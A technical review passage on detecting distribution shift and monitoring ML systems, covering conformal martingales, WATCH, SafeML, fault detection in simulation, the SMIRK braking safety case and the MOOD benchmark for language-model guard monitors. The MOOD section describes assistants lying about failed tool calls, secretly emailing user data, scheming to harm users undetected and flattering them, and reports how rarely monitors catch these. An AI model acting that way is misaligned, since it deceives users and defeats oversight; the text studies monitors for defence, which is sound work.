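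Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, showed more directly that an alarm can detect a real shift that doesn't affect the model's answers. Moving a classifier's features in some directions doesn't change the output of its last layer. The researchers moved the features of chest X-rays in such directions, and every output stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. An MMD test on the features raised an alarm in all six experiments, while a test on the outputs raised none.

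They then altered the images in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The feature test fired in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%. For a typical alteration, about 87% of the change in the features lay in directions that could not affect the five outputs they studied.

Whether the output test or the feature test works better depends on how performance is measured. Badea and colleagues looked at which signals could predict how much worse the model would get under an alteration it had not been fitted on. For the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true answer, the best signal was the change in the average predicted probability. Its typical error was less than half that of always guessing the average harm, while the feature signals did no better than that guess. For a loss of AUROC, the feature test was the best predictor, and the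 change in average probability did worse than guessing the average. A developer therefore has to decide which measure matters before choosing an alarm.

Both original classifiers had failed the study's quality requirement, and the researchers decided to keep them after seeing the results. They repeated the experiment with two better models and found the same separation between shifts in features and changes in answers. In the repeat, they also deliberately shifted the outputs. The output test detected all four of the larger shifts, and the feature test detected none.

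### Testing every day

A running system repeats its test, and each repetition can raise a false alarm. A daily test at the 5% level gives 0.05 × 365, or about 18, false alarms a year even if nothing changes. The chance of at least one in the first two weeks is 51%. Kore and colleagues did not correct their p-values for repeated testing, so a single crossing of the 5% line in their chart is weak evidence of a change.

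The operator could divide the 5% by 365, which limits the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%. Each test would then need a p-value below 0.00014. A test with 999 random splits can't give a p-value below 0.001, so it would never raise an alarm. More splits would allow smaller p-values, but the stricter threshold would still make small shifts harder to detect, and the operator would have to fix the number of tests in advance.

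A conformal test martingale avoids this by accumulating evidence from one input to the next. It works like a gambler who bets that something has changed:

1. Give each new input a conformal p-value (low for strange inputs), as when calibrating a single-input detector, but break ties at random. If nothing has changed, these p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
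2. Start with one unit of imaginary money and bet on each p-value before seeing it. A simple bet multiplies the money by 1.5 − p.
3. Raise an alarm when the money reaches 100.

Each input multiplies the money by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4 and one of 0.9 by 0.6. The bet is fair when nothing has changed, because the multiplier then averages 1. If a shift makes inputs stranger, so that the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the money typically grows by 24% per input and takes about 21 inputs to go from 1 to 100.

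The limit on false alarms comes from Ville's inequality. If nothing changes, then for any c,

P(the money ever reaches c times its starting value) ≤ 1/c

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100. In a fair game without debts, no stopping rule can raise the average final amount above the starting amount of 1. If the chance of reaching 100 were 2%, those cases alone would bring the average to at least 2. The chance of reaching 100 is therefore at most 1%, no matter how long the system runs or how often the operator checks it.

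That limit doesn't guarantee that the test will detect anything, since a gambler who never bets never raises an alarm. If the gambler always makes the simple bet, the money typically shrinks by about 4% per input while the inputs stay normal, because a loss reduces it by a larger factor than an equal gain increases it. After 1,000 normal inputs it would be around 10⁻²⁰, and the same shift would take about 230 inputs to detect instead of 21. Practical versions therefore keep some money out of the bets and move money between bets on low and high p-values.

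Another remedy is to restart the evidence regularly, as in the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure. This gives a weaker guarantee, that the average time to a false alarm is at least c inputs, but usually detects real changes sooner. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) points out that the traditional procedure relies on strong assumptions about the data before and after the change, which a developer usually can't supply. Conformal p-values avoid the need for these assumptions. Researchers are still studying how quickly a test can detect changes without them, as in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026).

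*Retrain or not retrain* (2021) used conformal martingales to decide when to retrain a model. In tests on wine quality data, three martingales began to rise soon after the data changed and reached about 10⁷⁰. They grew fastest for the model whose accuracy fell most.

These alarms all assume that the order of the inputs carries no information unless something has changed. Neighbouring video frames break that assumption. An outdoor camera would also set off an alarm every nightfall if the reference inputs came from the daytime. An operator would have to use well-separated scenes and include the normal daily cycle in the reference data.

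### Alarms only for harmful shifts

The most direct way to avoid alarms about harmless shifts is to track errors. A method Podkopaev and Ramdas published in 2021 uses the same kind of betting to accumulate evidence that the error rate has risen above an acceptable limit. It requires correct answers during operation. A hospital that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, can supply them because it eventually learns which patients developed it, but usually nobody is available to check a car's answers.

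*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) also uses correct answers, but checks whether it can adjust for a shift before raising an alarm. Suppose a sepsis model starts getting more young adult patients, a group that is well represented in its data and easy to predict. An ordinary martingale may raise an alarm because the ages have changed. WATCH estimates how much more common each kind of patient has become and gives similar patients in the reference data more weight. If the reweighted data account for the change, the p-values stay evenly spread and there is no alarm. If the new patients are much older than any in the reference data, or a new strain of infection makes the disease more severe in children, reweighting cannot account for the change and WATCH raises an alarm.

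WATCH uses a second martingale, computed only from the inputs, to determine when to start reweighting. This martingale also helps identify the type of shift. If both martingales rise, the cause is probably a covariate shift too large to correct for, while a rise in only the main one is probably due to a concept shift.

In one experiment, the researchers changed the mix of people in a US survey of medical spending. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm even though the model's prediction intervals still contained the true answer at least 90% of the time, as intended. WATCH did not raise an alarm. On brightened photographs, the ordinary martingale reacted to very mild changes, while WATCH raised an alarm only at the strongest level, when 70% of the images were altered.

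WATCH also detected concept shifts faster than the method by Podkopaev and Ramdas. When the chance of ever raising a false alarm was limited to 1%, WATCH needed on average 116, 190 and 173 inputs on three datasets, while the other method needed 537, 603 and 803. Most of that advantage disappeared when only the average frequency of false alarms was limited. WATCH then needed 102, 156 and 143 inputs, compared with 111, 154 and 193 for the other method.

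The two methods also detect different things. WATCH can raise an alarm if a model's errors become unexpectedly small, because it bets on high p-values as well as low ones. Tracking errors is slower but corresponds more closely to a claim in a safety case, such as a maximum miss rate. The false alarm limit for WATCH holds only if the estimated weights are right, so an alarm may mean that the weights are wrong. Prinster and colleagues corrected their general theorem after publication because it omitted a condition on how shifts may depend on earlier data, but the correction does not affect the covariate-shift case they tested.

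Other methods try to work without labels once the model is in use. Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict which inputs the original model will get badly wrong, then watch for a rise in the share of such inputs. The method depends on how well the second model predicts these errors. When Badea and colleagues built a version for chest X-rays, the second model's predictions explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in error, which they say was too weak for a fair test of the method.

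Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, train a monitor on degraded images. For a road-sign classifier, they add haze and blur at several strengths and measure the classifier's accuracy on each degraded dataset. A dataset with accuracy above 90% might be labelled "normal operation", and one below 20% "emergency stop". The monitor learns to predict this label from an image, so it can avoid raising an alarm for haze that doesn't much reduce the classifier's accuracy. It needs labelled data only before deployment. However, the developer has to foresee each kind of degradation, and the simulated haze has to resemble real haze. Without labels from operation, none of these methods can detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

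### Buffer size and delay

*SafeML*, a method from 2020, was designed for use while a system is running. During training, it stores the distribution of each feature for each class. In operation, it collects unlabelled inputs in a buffer, groups them by predicted class, and measures how far each group's feature distributions are from the stored ones. The system continues if the distance is small, but if it is large, a car, for example, could prompt the driver to take over.

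The choice of distance matters because each one reacts to a different kind of change. Developers have several alternatives to the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. The Kuiper distance adds together the largest gap in each direction between the two cumulative curves, the Wasserstein distance is the area between the curves, and the Anderson-Darling distance gives extra weight to extreme values.

The method also converts these distances into an estimate of accuracy, but the estimate can be badly wrong. On a small artificial dataset, a linear classifier was right only 51% of the time in its worst trial, while the five distance-based estimates ranged from 76% to 99%. The estimates were within nine percentage points of the true accuracy for the four classifiers that did well on those data, but estimates that are reliable only for good classifiers give little protection. The experiments split each dataset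 at random, so they did not test what happens after a real shift.

A larger buffer can detect smaller shifts but takes longer to fill. With a large reference sample, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 5% level has roughly an even chance of detecting a gap of size D once the buffer holds (1.36/D)² independent inputs. If a car meets one independent scene every ten seconds, the delays are:

| Gap between the distributions | Scenes needed | Time to fill the buffer |
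|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 15 | 2.5 minutes |
| 0.10 | 185 | 31 minutes |
| 0.05 | 740 | 2 hours |

The first row corresponds to the earlier example in which dusk scenes rose from 5% to 40%, if dusk scenes are darker than all the others.

A large buffer can also be slow to react to a sudden change, because it still contains old inputs. If 100 of the latest 1,000 images come from after the change, the test has to detect a shift in only 10% of its sample. With 1,000 images, Rabanser and colleagues' best test detected such shifts 54% of the time, compared with 84% when all the images had changed. An operator could run a short buffer to detect large shifts and a long one to detect small shifts, as long as the thresholds account for the extra tests.

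Delay is especially important in control, where a system may crash before the buffer is full. *OOD-RL-Bench* measured delay in LunarLander, a simulation in which a trained program has to land a spacecraft. Each run had up to 500 steps, and a fault such as a noisy sensor or a stuck engine began at step 166. The table gives averages over nine kinds of fault for five of the eight detectors. If a detector never raised an alarm, its delay counted as 334 steps, the time left in the run.

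| Detector | AUROC | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Error of a model that predicts the next state | 0.874 | 271.9 |
| Statistics over a window of recent steps | 0.839 | 49.2 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 108.9 |
| Cumulative sum of deviations | 0.495 | 145.5 |

The detector with the best AUROC had the longest delay, because its threshold was the highest score seen in held-out normal flights. Scores during a fault were usually higher than normal but often stayed below that maximum. When a fault made the craft respond too strongly to its engines, this detector took 297 steps on average to raise an alarm, compared with 27 for the window statistics, although their AUROCs were similar (0.927 and 0.899).

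A short detection delay can also be misleading. The cumulative sum did no better than chance at separating faulty from normal steps, but its average delay was about half that of the best-ranked detector. A detector that raises alarms constantly would have a delay of zero, so developers have to report the delay together with the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

The experiment also showed that comparing inputs from before and after a suspected change can be misleading. One detector measured how quickly similar trajectories drift apart, and its scores tended to rise towards the end of a flight even without a fault. On fault-free flights, it separated early steps from late ones with an AUROC of 0.812. When its scores during real faults were compared with scores from the same stage of normal flights, its AUROC was only 0.539. A hospital could take a similar precaution by comparing this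 January's X-rays with those from earlier Januaries, since an ordinary flu season could otherwise set off the alarm.

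## Experiments with monitors for language models

Most of the experiments so far depended on knowing what was in a model's training data. Anthony and colleagues could test detectors on ink marks because they had kept ink out of the training images. Researchers can't easily do this with a language model trained on much of the web. Almost any long message is new as an exact string of words, but its language, topic and type of request very probably appeared in the training text. Whether the message counts as unfamiliar depends on which of these similarities matter, and researchers have not agreed on which do.

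Language models are also trained in stages, so an input can resemble the training data from one stage but not another. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model may be trained on thousands of pages about insecure code without learning to treat it as a safety problem.

Guard models are also hard to test on inputs outside their training data. A guard model is a classifier that reads a conversation between a user and an AI assistant and estimates the probability that the conversation is unsafe. Developers have trained existing guards on very large collections of known failures, so researchers would first have to discover a new kind of failure. Developers would probably then add it to the next guard's training data.

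### Holding back seven kinds of failure

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their own guards on restricted data. Their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), is unrelated to the materials benchmark of the same name. They trained the guards on 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. To build these conversations, they took prompts from the public dataset HH-RLHF, had a language model write responses with varying degrees of harmful intent, and used a second model to judge how harmful each response was.

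They then tested the guards on seven kinds of failure that they had kept out of this set. Four come with unusual prompts:

- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, for instance by encoding a harmful request
- deception about missing or failed tools
- hidden tool calls, such as secretly emailing the user's data to someone
- insecure code.

In the other three, the assistant responds abnormally to ordinary prompts. It plans in its private reasoning to harm the user without being detected (scheming), flatters the user absurdly (sycophancy), or nudges the user towards self-damaging behaviour (controlling).

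In one of the tool conversations, a user asks for a gym playlist. The assistant calls the right function, gets an error message, and tells the user the playlist is ready. Nothing in the wording is alarming, so a monitor has to connect the error with the reply to detect the lie.

Feng and colleagues checked whether the failures had leaked into the guard's training data by having a language model look for each one in a sample of that data. The model flagged controlling behaviour in 7.8% of the sampled conversations, jailbreaks in 2.9%, and each of the other failures in at most 1.4%. They attribute most of these matches to the model's mistakes. That may be right, but the guard also did far better on controlling responses than on any other failure, so controlling responses may be less unfamiliar to it than the others.

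The restriction applies only to the later training. Feng and colleagues built their guards on Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, two families of openly available models, and did not control the pretraining data. They argue that a guard learns what counts as unsafe mainly from its later training. Their results are consistent with this. A guard built on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations but 0.0% of the insecure code, although its pretraining text surely included discussions of software vulnerabilities. "Out of distribution" in MOOD therefore means unlike the labelled safety data, but not necessarily unlike the pretraining data.

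### Perplexity and the combined score

Feng and colleagues added detectors to the guard, so that the monitor could flag a conversation for being either unsafe or unfamiliar. One detector uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. They trained a model to predict the safe training conversations token by token, then used it to score new ones. If the model gives probability p_i to the i-th of n tokens, based on the tokens before it, then

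perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p_i)

A model that gives every token a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Perplexity is a per-token version of Glow's likelihood score, so unfamiliar text that is easy to predict could likewise get a low perplexity and seem typical.

Another problem is that perplexity averages over the tokens, so a few very unlikely ones may raise it only slightly. Suppose a conversation has 200 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. If five of them had a probability of 0.001 instead, the perplexity would rise only from 2 to 2.34. If every token were slightly unusual, with a probability of 0.3, the perplexity would be 3.33.

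Flattery resembles the second case. When Feng and colleagues plotted the perplexity of individual tokens, many words in a sycophantic response stood out, but very few did in a conversation where the user asked for a pizza and the assistant called a mortgage calculator. A detector could look only at the most surprising tokens, but this would probably cause more false alarms, because names and typos in harmless conversations are surprising too.

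The other main detector measures the Mahalanobis distance between a new conversation and the safe training conversations, using the guard's own features at the last token. These distances typically run from 50 to 100, while the guard's scores are much smaller, so the researchers combine them in a weighted sum:

combined score = guard score + λ · detector score

Suppose λ is 0.05 and the guard gives two conversations the same score of −2. If their distances are 60 and 100, the combined scores are 1 and 3, and a threshold of 2 flags only the second. When the researchers use both detectors, they first average the two normalised scores.

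They chose the largest λ that did not reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught at a 1% false positive rate. This method requires no examples of the held-out failures. They set the alarm threshold so that 1% of 2,160 familiar safe conversations scored above it, so the threshold depends on about 22 conversations.

### What the detectors added

The table gives the percentage of unsafe conversations that each monitor caught (its recall), with Gemma 2 9B as the base model.

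| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8 | 91.1 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 61.1 | 64.7 | 70.0 |
| Missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 0.1 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 51.4 |
| Sycophancy | 49.9 | 58.6 | 53.8 | 59.9 |
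| Controlling | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Average of all eight | 38.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 | 45.7 |
| Average of the seven held-out failures | 31.3 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 39.2 |

Feng and colleagues report the average of all eight sets, including the familiar unsafe conversations. Leaving those conversations out lowers every figure but slightly increases the two detectors' combined contribution, from 6.9 to 7.9 percentage points.

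An ensemble of five guards, which used the highest suspicion score from any member, averaged 37.1% over the eight sets, worse than a single guard. The five had learned nearly the same thing, so their scores rose and fell together.

Most of the improvement was on failures that the guard already caught fairly often. No method reached 20% recall on deceptive tool use or insecure code. The best result was 14.7% on hidden tool calls, from a model that graded each conversation against written rules and did badly almost everywhere else. Adding perplexity lowered recall on hidden tool calls, probably because function calls follow a rigid format and are easy to predict. The best combination in the table caught only 2.7% of conversations in which the assistant lies about a failed function call, although the paper's opening illustration shows a detector catching one.

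The gain depends on the threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the guard alone averaged 33.7% and the guard with both detectors 35.5%, a gain of less than two points. At 2%, adding only Mahalanobis distance to the guard raised the average by about 12 points. (At 1%, the same comparison gives 43.1% with Mahalanobis distance and 44.8% with both, slightly lower than the main results.) A service with a million safe conversations a day would get 5,000 false alarms even at the 0.5% rate, so its operator may need a threshold at which these detectors hardly help.

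The other reason is the choice of features. Feng and colleagues tried six ways of computing the Mahalanobis distance. Five gave average recalls between 39.3% and 40.6%, barely above the guard alone. The sixth, which used the guard's features at the last token, gave 44.8%. If they picked that version because of its results on the held-out failures, the 44.8% figure is somewhat optimistic, even though they set λ without looking at those failures.

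Detectors used without a guard tend to do much worse. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, tested standard methods on six collections of toxic messages. To catch 95% of the toxic messages, most of these methods had to flag more than 90% of the safe ones. Both guards and detectors were close to chance at separating preferred responses in HH-RLHF from rejected ones. The preferred and rejected responses often differ by only a few words, and some preferred ones contain profanity, which a detector then learns to treat as normal.

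Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found similarly uneven results in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained others. They then trained detectors on easy questions that the model answered properly, and tested whether the detectors could flag its use of the shortcut on hard ones. The best detectors were perfect or nearly so on arithmetic, but most were close to chance on several other tasks.

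Detection was mostly easier in an earlier version with one name for each behaviour, apparently because the detectors could detect the name itself. Johnston and colleagues also found that most detectors using a model's internal activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between the scores of different methods, so combining them would add little protection.

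### Harmless conversations in Swahili

MOOD also includes 500 safe conversations that Feng and colleagues machine-translated into Swahili. They are harmless, so every alarm on them is false.

| Monitor | Average recall | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With a model's stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
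| With both detectors | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis combination flagged nearly all the harmless Swahili conversations and almost none of the insecure code. It correctly detected that Swahili is unlike the English training data, but its flags were unrelated to danger. The 1% false positive rate counts only familiar safe conversations, so flagging unfamiliar safe ones doesn't lower the recall figures. A monitor could get a perfect score on the held-out failures by flagging everything unfamiliar.

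Suppose 1% of a service's million daily conversations are in Swahili and all of them are safe. The Mahalanobis combination would raise about 9,840 false alarms on those 10,000 conversations and about 9,900 on the other 990,000. Swahili speakers would effectively lose the service if alarms block responses, or lose much of their privacy if alarms send conversations to human reviewers.

Feng and colleagues added only 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's training data, and the share flagged fell to 7.6% without reducing average recall. That is still more than seven times the rate for familiar conversations. The rate might be higher in a live service, because the test conversations were translations of the same kind of English prompt, whereas real Swahili speakers will ask about other things and often mix in English.

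Like a list of conditions for coverage, the remedy works only for groups the developer thinks of. If the developer overlooks people who write in a regional dialect or use a speech device, the first sign of the gap may be a run of false alarms. A developer could first log alarms without blocking anything, have people review a sample, and add the harmless cases to the training data.

MOOD contains no harmful conversations in Swahili, so it does not measure one risk of adding examples. Once the detector accepts Swahili, catching harmful conversations in that language depends mostly on the guard. The guard flagged none of the safe Swahili conversations, but a guard that never flags Swahili would have had the same result.

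Ganguly and colleagues are more optimistic about other languages. Their detector uses three models that turn text into vectors to compare a text with its nearest neighbours among safe English texts. It had an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982 on toxic prompts in 14 languages. However, the safe texts in this test came from the same English collections as the training data, so a detector that flagged everything in a foreign language would have scored about as well on the 13 languages other than English. The AUROC on English prompts was 0.980, so the detector responds to more than language, but the test doesn't show that it would accept a harmless question in Japanese.

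Guards can acquire a similar bias from their training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a guard from the company Astroware AI, warns that a guard may learn to associate a language or script with danger if its training data use translation mainly to disguise harmful requests. The company therefore included both harmful and harmless examples in 46 languages.

### Larger models and more varied data

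Feng and colleagues tested three sizes of each model family, which bears on whether a bigger guard could make detectors unnecessary. The recalls given here are averages over all eight test sets.

| Base model | Guard alone | Guard with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 45.7% |
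| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 40.8% |

The smallest Qwen guard with both detectors slightly outperformed a guard about 20 times its size without them. Feng and colleagues infer that the improvement with size would probably continue in larger models. The Gemma results are a reason to doubt this, at least for the combined monitors, because from 9B to 27B the guard alone improved a little but the combination got worse. Feng and colleagues suggest that their training settings may not have suited the largest model.

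The rule for choosing λ may also have contributed. At 27B, the combination scored within about two points of the guard alone on every test set, which suggests λ was very small. That guard caught 92.6% of familiar unsafe conversations, and a larger λ may have made the combination miss a few of them. If so, the rule gives the detector the least weight when the guard does best on familiar data, even if the guard does badly on unfamiliar failures.

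Johnston and colleagues found detection harder on Llama 3.1 8B, the more capable of their two models, than on Mistral 7B. The Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC was 0.741 on Llama and 0.816 on Mistral. They don't claim a trend from two models, and Llama had learned the faulty behaviour less strongly on some tasks, which left less to detect.

More varied training data might also help. Feng and colleagues tested this with their Gemma 2 9B guard. For each held-out failure, they compared two ways of adding the other six to the training data. In the first, they trained six guards, each with one of the six failures added, and counted a conversation as caught if any guard flagged it. In the second, they trained a single guard with all six added. Both methods benefit if one of the six happens to resemble the failure being tested, so an advantage for the single guard should come from learning about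 varied failures together.

| Failure under test | Any of six guards | One guard trained on all six |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing or failed tools | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Sycophancy | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Training on a variety of failures helped guards a lot with scheming and hidden tool calls but hardly at all with most other kinds of failure, and Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on variety alone. The insecure code result supports this conclusion, since even a guard trained on six other kinds of failure missed 98% of the insecure code.

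But the comparison is biased against variety. Each of the six guards has its own 1% false positive rate, so together they may flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations, while the single guard flags 1%. At equal false positive rates, the single guard would look better.

The single guards also caught 51.8% of the held-out failures on average, compared with 39.2% for the original guard with both detectors. Part of that advantage comes from similar test sets, since training on one kind of tool deception helps a guard catch the other. Even so, collecting more kinds of failure seems to have helped more than adding detectors. The experiment used guards without detectors, so it doesn't show how much a detector would add to a guard with more varied training.

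How well a monitor generalises also depends on how much the new data differ from its training data. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a detector of harmful prompts that lost only 4 to 8 points of F1, a score combining precision and recall, when its developers trained it on one dataset and tested it on others. Those datasets differ in style and difficulty, but all test for harmful requests. In MOOD, where whole kinds of failure are missing from training, the Gemma 2 9B guard's recall fell from 90.8% on familiar unsafe conversations to an average of 31.3% on unfamiliar ones.

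## A worked safety case: pedestrian emergency braking in simulation

SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake from earlier sections, has an unusually complete public record. Its developers, a group of Swedish companies and researchers, published the code, the images and a safety case that follows AMLAS, so outsiders can trace a claim from the hazard analysis to the driving tests. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* concludes that the evidence is enough to show that the machine-learned component is safe within its ODD. The published figures support much of that conclusion, but they also contain signs of a fault that the safety case does not discuss.

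The ODD is deliberately small. It consists of country roads in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. SMIRK works in five steps:

1. The radar detects an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds.
2. YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether the object resembles the training data.
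4. A few rules check that the result is physically plausible (for example, pedestrians do not fly).
5. If the object passes, the car brakes at full power.

### How rejecting unfamiliar input became a requirement

The top-level requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. In a hazard workshop, the developers identified two ways to violate it. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. Or it might brake for something else, such as a traffic cone. This "ghost braking" can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it.

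Each hazard led to a requirement on the machine-learned component. The "if" requires it to identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports less than four seconds to a collision, and the "only if" requires it to "reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data". The autoencoder is included to meet the second requirement.

In most of the designs described so far, an alarm makes the system more cautious, but here an alarm from the autoencoder cancels the braking and leaves the driver in control. If the autoencoder raises a false alarm on a real pedestrian, the system therefore fails to brake. That may be acceptable in a driver-assistance system, where somebody is watching the road, but a driverless car would have nobody to take over.

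An autoencoder also cannot do everything the wording requires, because a novelty score does not show whether YOLOv5 was wrong. The autoencoder might accept a statue of a man in a suit and reject a real person in unusual clothes.

The developers then set numerical limits. For instance, SMIRK may miss pedestrians in at most 7% of images within 50 metres and produce at most 0.1 false positives per 100 images within 80 metres. Another limit, 93% accuracy within 80 metres, comes from an example in AMLAS. The developers checked that SMIRK could work with that figure but did not derive it from an acceptable number of accidents.

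### Images made to order

The data requirements follow the four properties in AMLAS. One relevance requirement reads, "All data samples containing pedestrians shall include one single pedestrian." For completeness, the data must include "all types of pedestrians according to the demographics of the ODD". For accuracy, "All pedestrians present in the data samples shall be correctly labeled." The accuracy requirement is easy to meet in simulation, because the simulator can record which pixels it drew as a pedestrian.

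The "demographics" came from the simulator's catalogue of objects. The catalogue had six adults in casual or business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker, so the ODD covered only those eight figures. Heyn and colleagues' interviewees described the same practice of letting the available data determine the domain.

Each figure appears in 616 scenarios. In 560 of them, the figure crosses the road from the left or the right at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten starting distances. In the other 56, it walks or runs along the road, towards the car or away from it. With eight figures, there are 8 × 616 = 4,928 pedestrian scenarios. Another 100 scenarios show a sphere, cube, cone, pyramid or cylinder crossing the road, and these shapes are the only OOD objects.

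The developers split the data by figure and shape, much as Dario and colleagues split their images by runway:

| Dataset | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, businessman | cylinder |
| Internal test | woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | sphere, cone |
| Verification | businesswoman, boy, construction worker | cube, pyramid |

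This split is a stricter test than a random one, but it leaves the training data without any children or construction workers, so the training data does not meet the requirement for all types of pedestrians even though the full dataset does.

Reviewers checked the requirements and the data specification in two Fagan inspections, a formal kind of document review. They first read the document individually and noted problems, then met two weeks later to compare findings. The authors revised the text, and the reviewers who had raised each problem confirmed the correction. The inspection of the requirements led to two additions, that SMIRK should identify pedestrians regardless of their size and regardless of their appearance.

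Automated tests then checked the images. Some applied simple rules, such as requiring every box around a pedestrian to lie inside the image. Others checked distributions, including where pedestrians appear in the image and how far away they are. A colour histogram served as a reference for new images, so a batch taken at night would stand out. The developers also compared the mix of pedestrians with Swedish accident statistics. Children make up 12.5% of SMIRK's pedestrians and 12% of those killed in collisions with vehicles; for women, the shares are 37.5% and 31%. The developers raised the share of women to reduce the risk of gender bias.

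### The autoencoder's settings

The developers first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image, which looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog. But a cone occupies so few pixels that it hardly changed the reconstruction error, so they switched to the crop inside YOLOv5's bounding box, stretched to a standard shape. The autoencoder encodes this crop as 1,024 numbers, and SMIRK rejects the object if the reconstruction error exceeds 0.004.

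They chose a threshold of 0.004 because it rejected roughly as many validation images as there were images of cylinders. Cylinders appear in 0.23% of the development data, so with 27,843 validation images, the threshold probably depended on about 64 pictures of a single shape. This method leaves no deliberate margin for pedestrians who look a little unusual.

The autoencoder is active only for objects at least 10 metres away, because it could not reliably tell cylinders from people at close range, where there were few training images. This limit usually has little effect. An object four seconds away at 10 metres is approaching at only 9 km/h, so SMIRK usually makes its decision when the object is much farther away.

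The other rule is that a rejected object stays rejected, whatever later images show. The developers justify this by the ODD, which allows only one object in a scene. The rule prevents a cone that looks like a person in one frame out of ten from triggering the brakes. But it also applies to a pedestrian whom the autoencoder rejects by mistake.

### Results on single images

Engineers who had not helped develop the model ran the verification tests. The table shows the results for YOLOv5 alone and with the autoencoder.

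| Measure | Limit | Internal test: alone | Internal test: with autoencoder | Verification: alone | Verification: with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.42% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |
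| Recall on occluded pedestrians | none | 78.2% | 76.2% | 84.0% | 78.1% |

"Occluded" here means that the pedestrian is partly outside the picture.

The autoencoder worked as intended. YOLOv5 alone exceeded the limit on false positives in both datasets. With the autoencoder added, SMIRK rejected every basic shape within 80 metres, and the few remaining false positives were real pedestrians with badly placed bounding boxes. On the internal test data, the autoencoder also caused SMIRK to miss 20 more pedestrians in 61,845 images.

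The loss of correct detections was far higher on the verification data. The autoencoder discarded 2,762 correct detections, all within 50 metres, and removed 307 false positives within 80 metres, or about nine correct detections for every false one. This ratio depends on how many shapes the developers put in the data, and nobody knows how often a real driver would meet such objects.

In the published results for men, women and children, 2,546 of the 2,762 lost detections were of men, and the only man in the verification data is the construction worker. He was not in YOLOv5's training data either, but YOLOv5 alone missed him in only 54 of 67,609 images. Adding the autoencoder raised that to 2,600. If the three pedestrian figures appear about equally often within 50 metres, SMIRK missed the construction worker there in 8% to 9% of images, above the 7% limit.

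The safety case does not mention this. It identifies children as the most troublesome group, shows that SMIRK meets the limits for them, and concludes that SMIRK meets every requirement. The overall miss rate of 3.2% is below the 7% limit, but the requirement to identify pedestrians irrespective of their appearance is hard to reconcile with the result for the construction worker. He is inside the ODD but unlike the training data, so the autoencoder correctly flags him as unfamiliar, but SMIRK should not cancel braking for that reason.

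The five-frame measure also has inconsistent limits. The written requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, SMIRK misses a pedestrian at most once, but the test reports allow 3% of sequences to fail. In verification 2.3% failed, which meets the looser limit but not the written one. Without the autoencoder, SMIRK would have easily met both.

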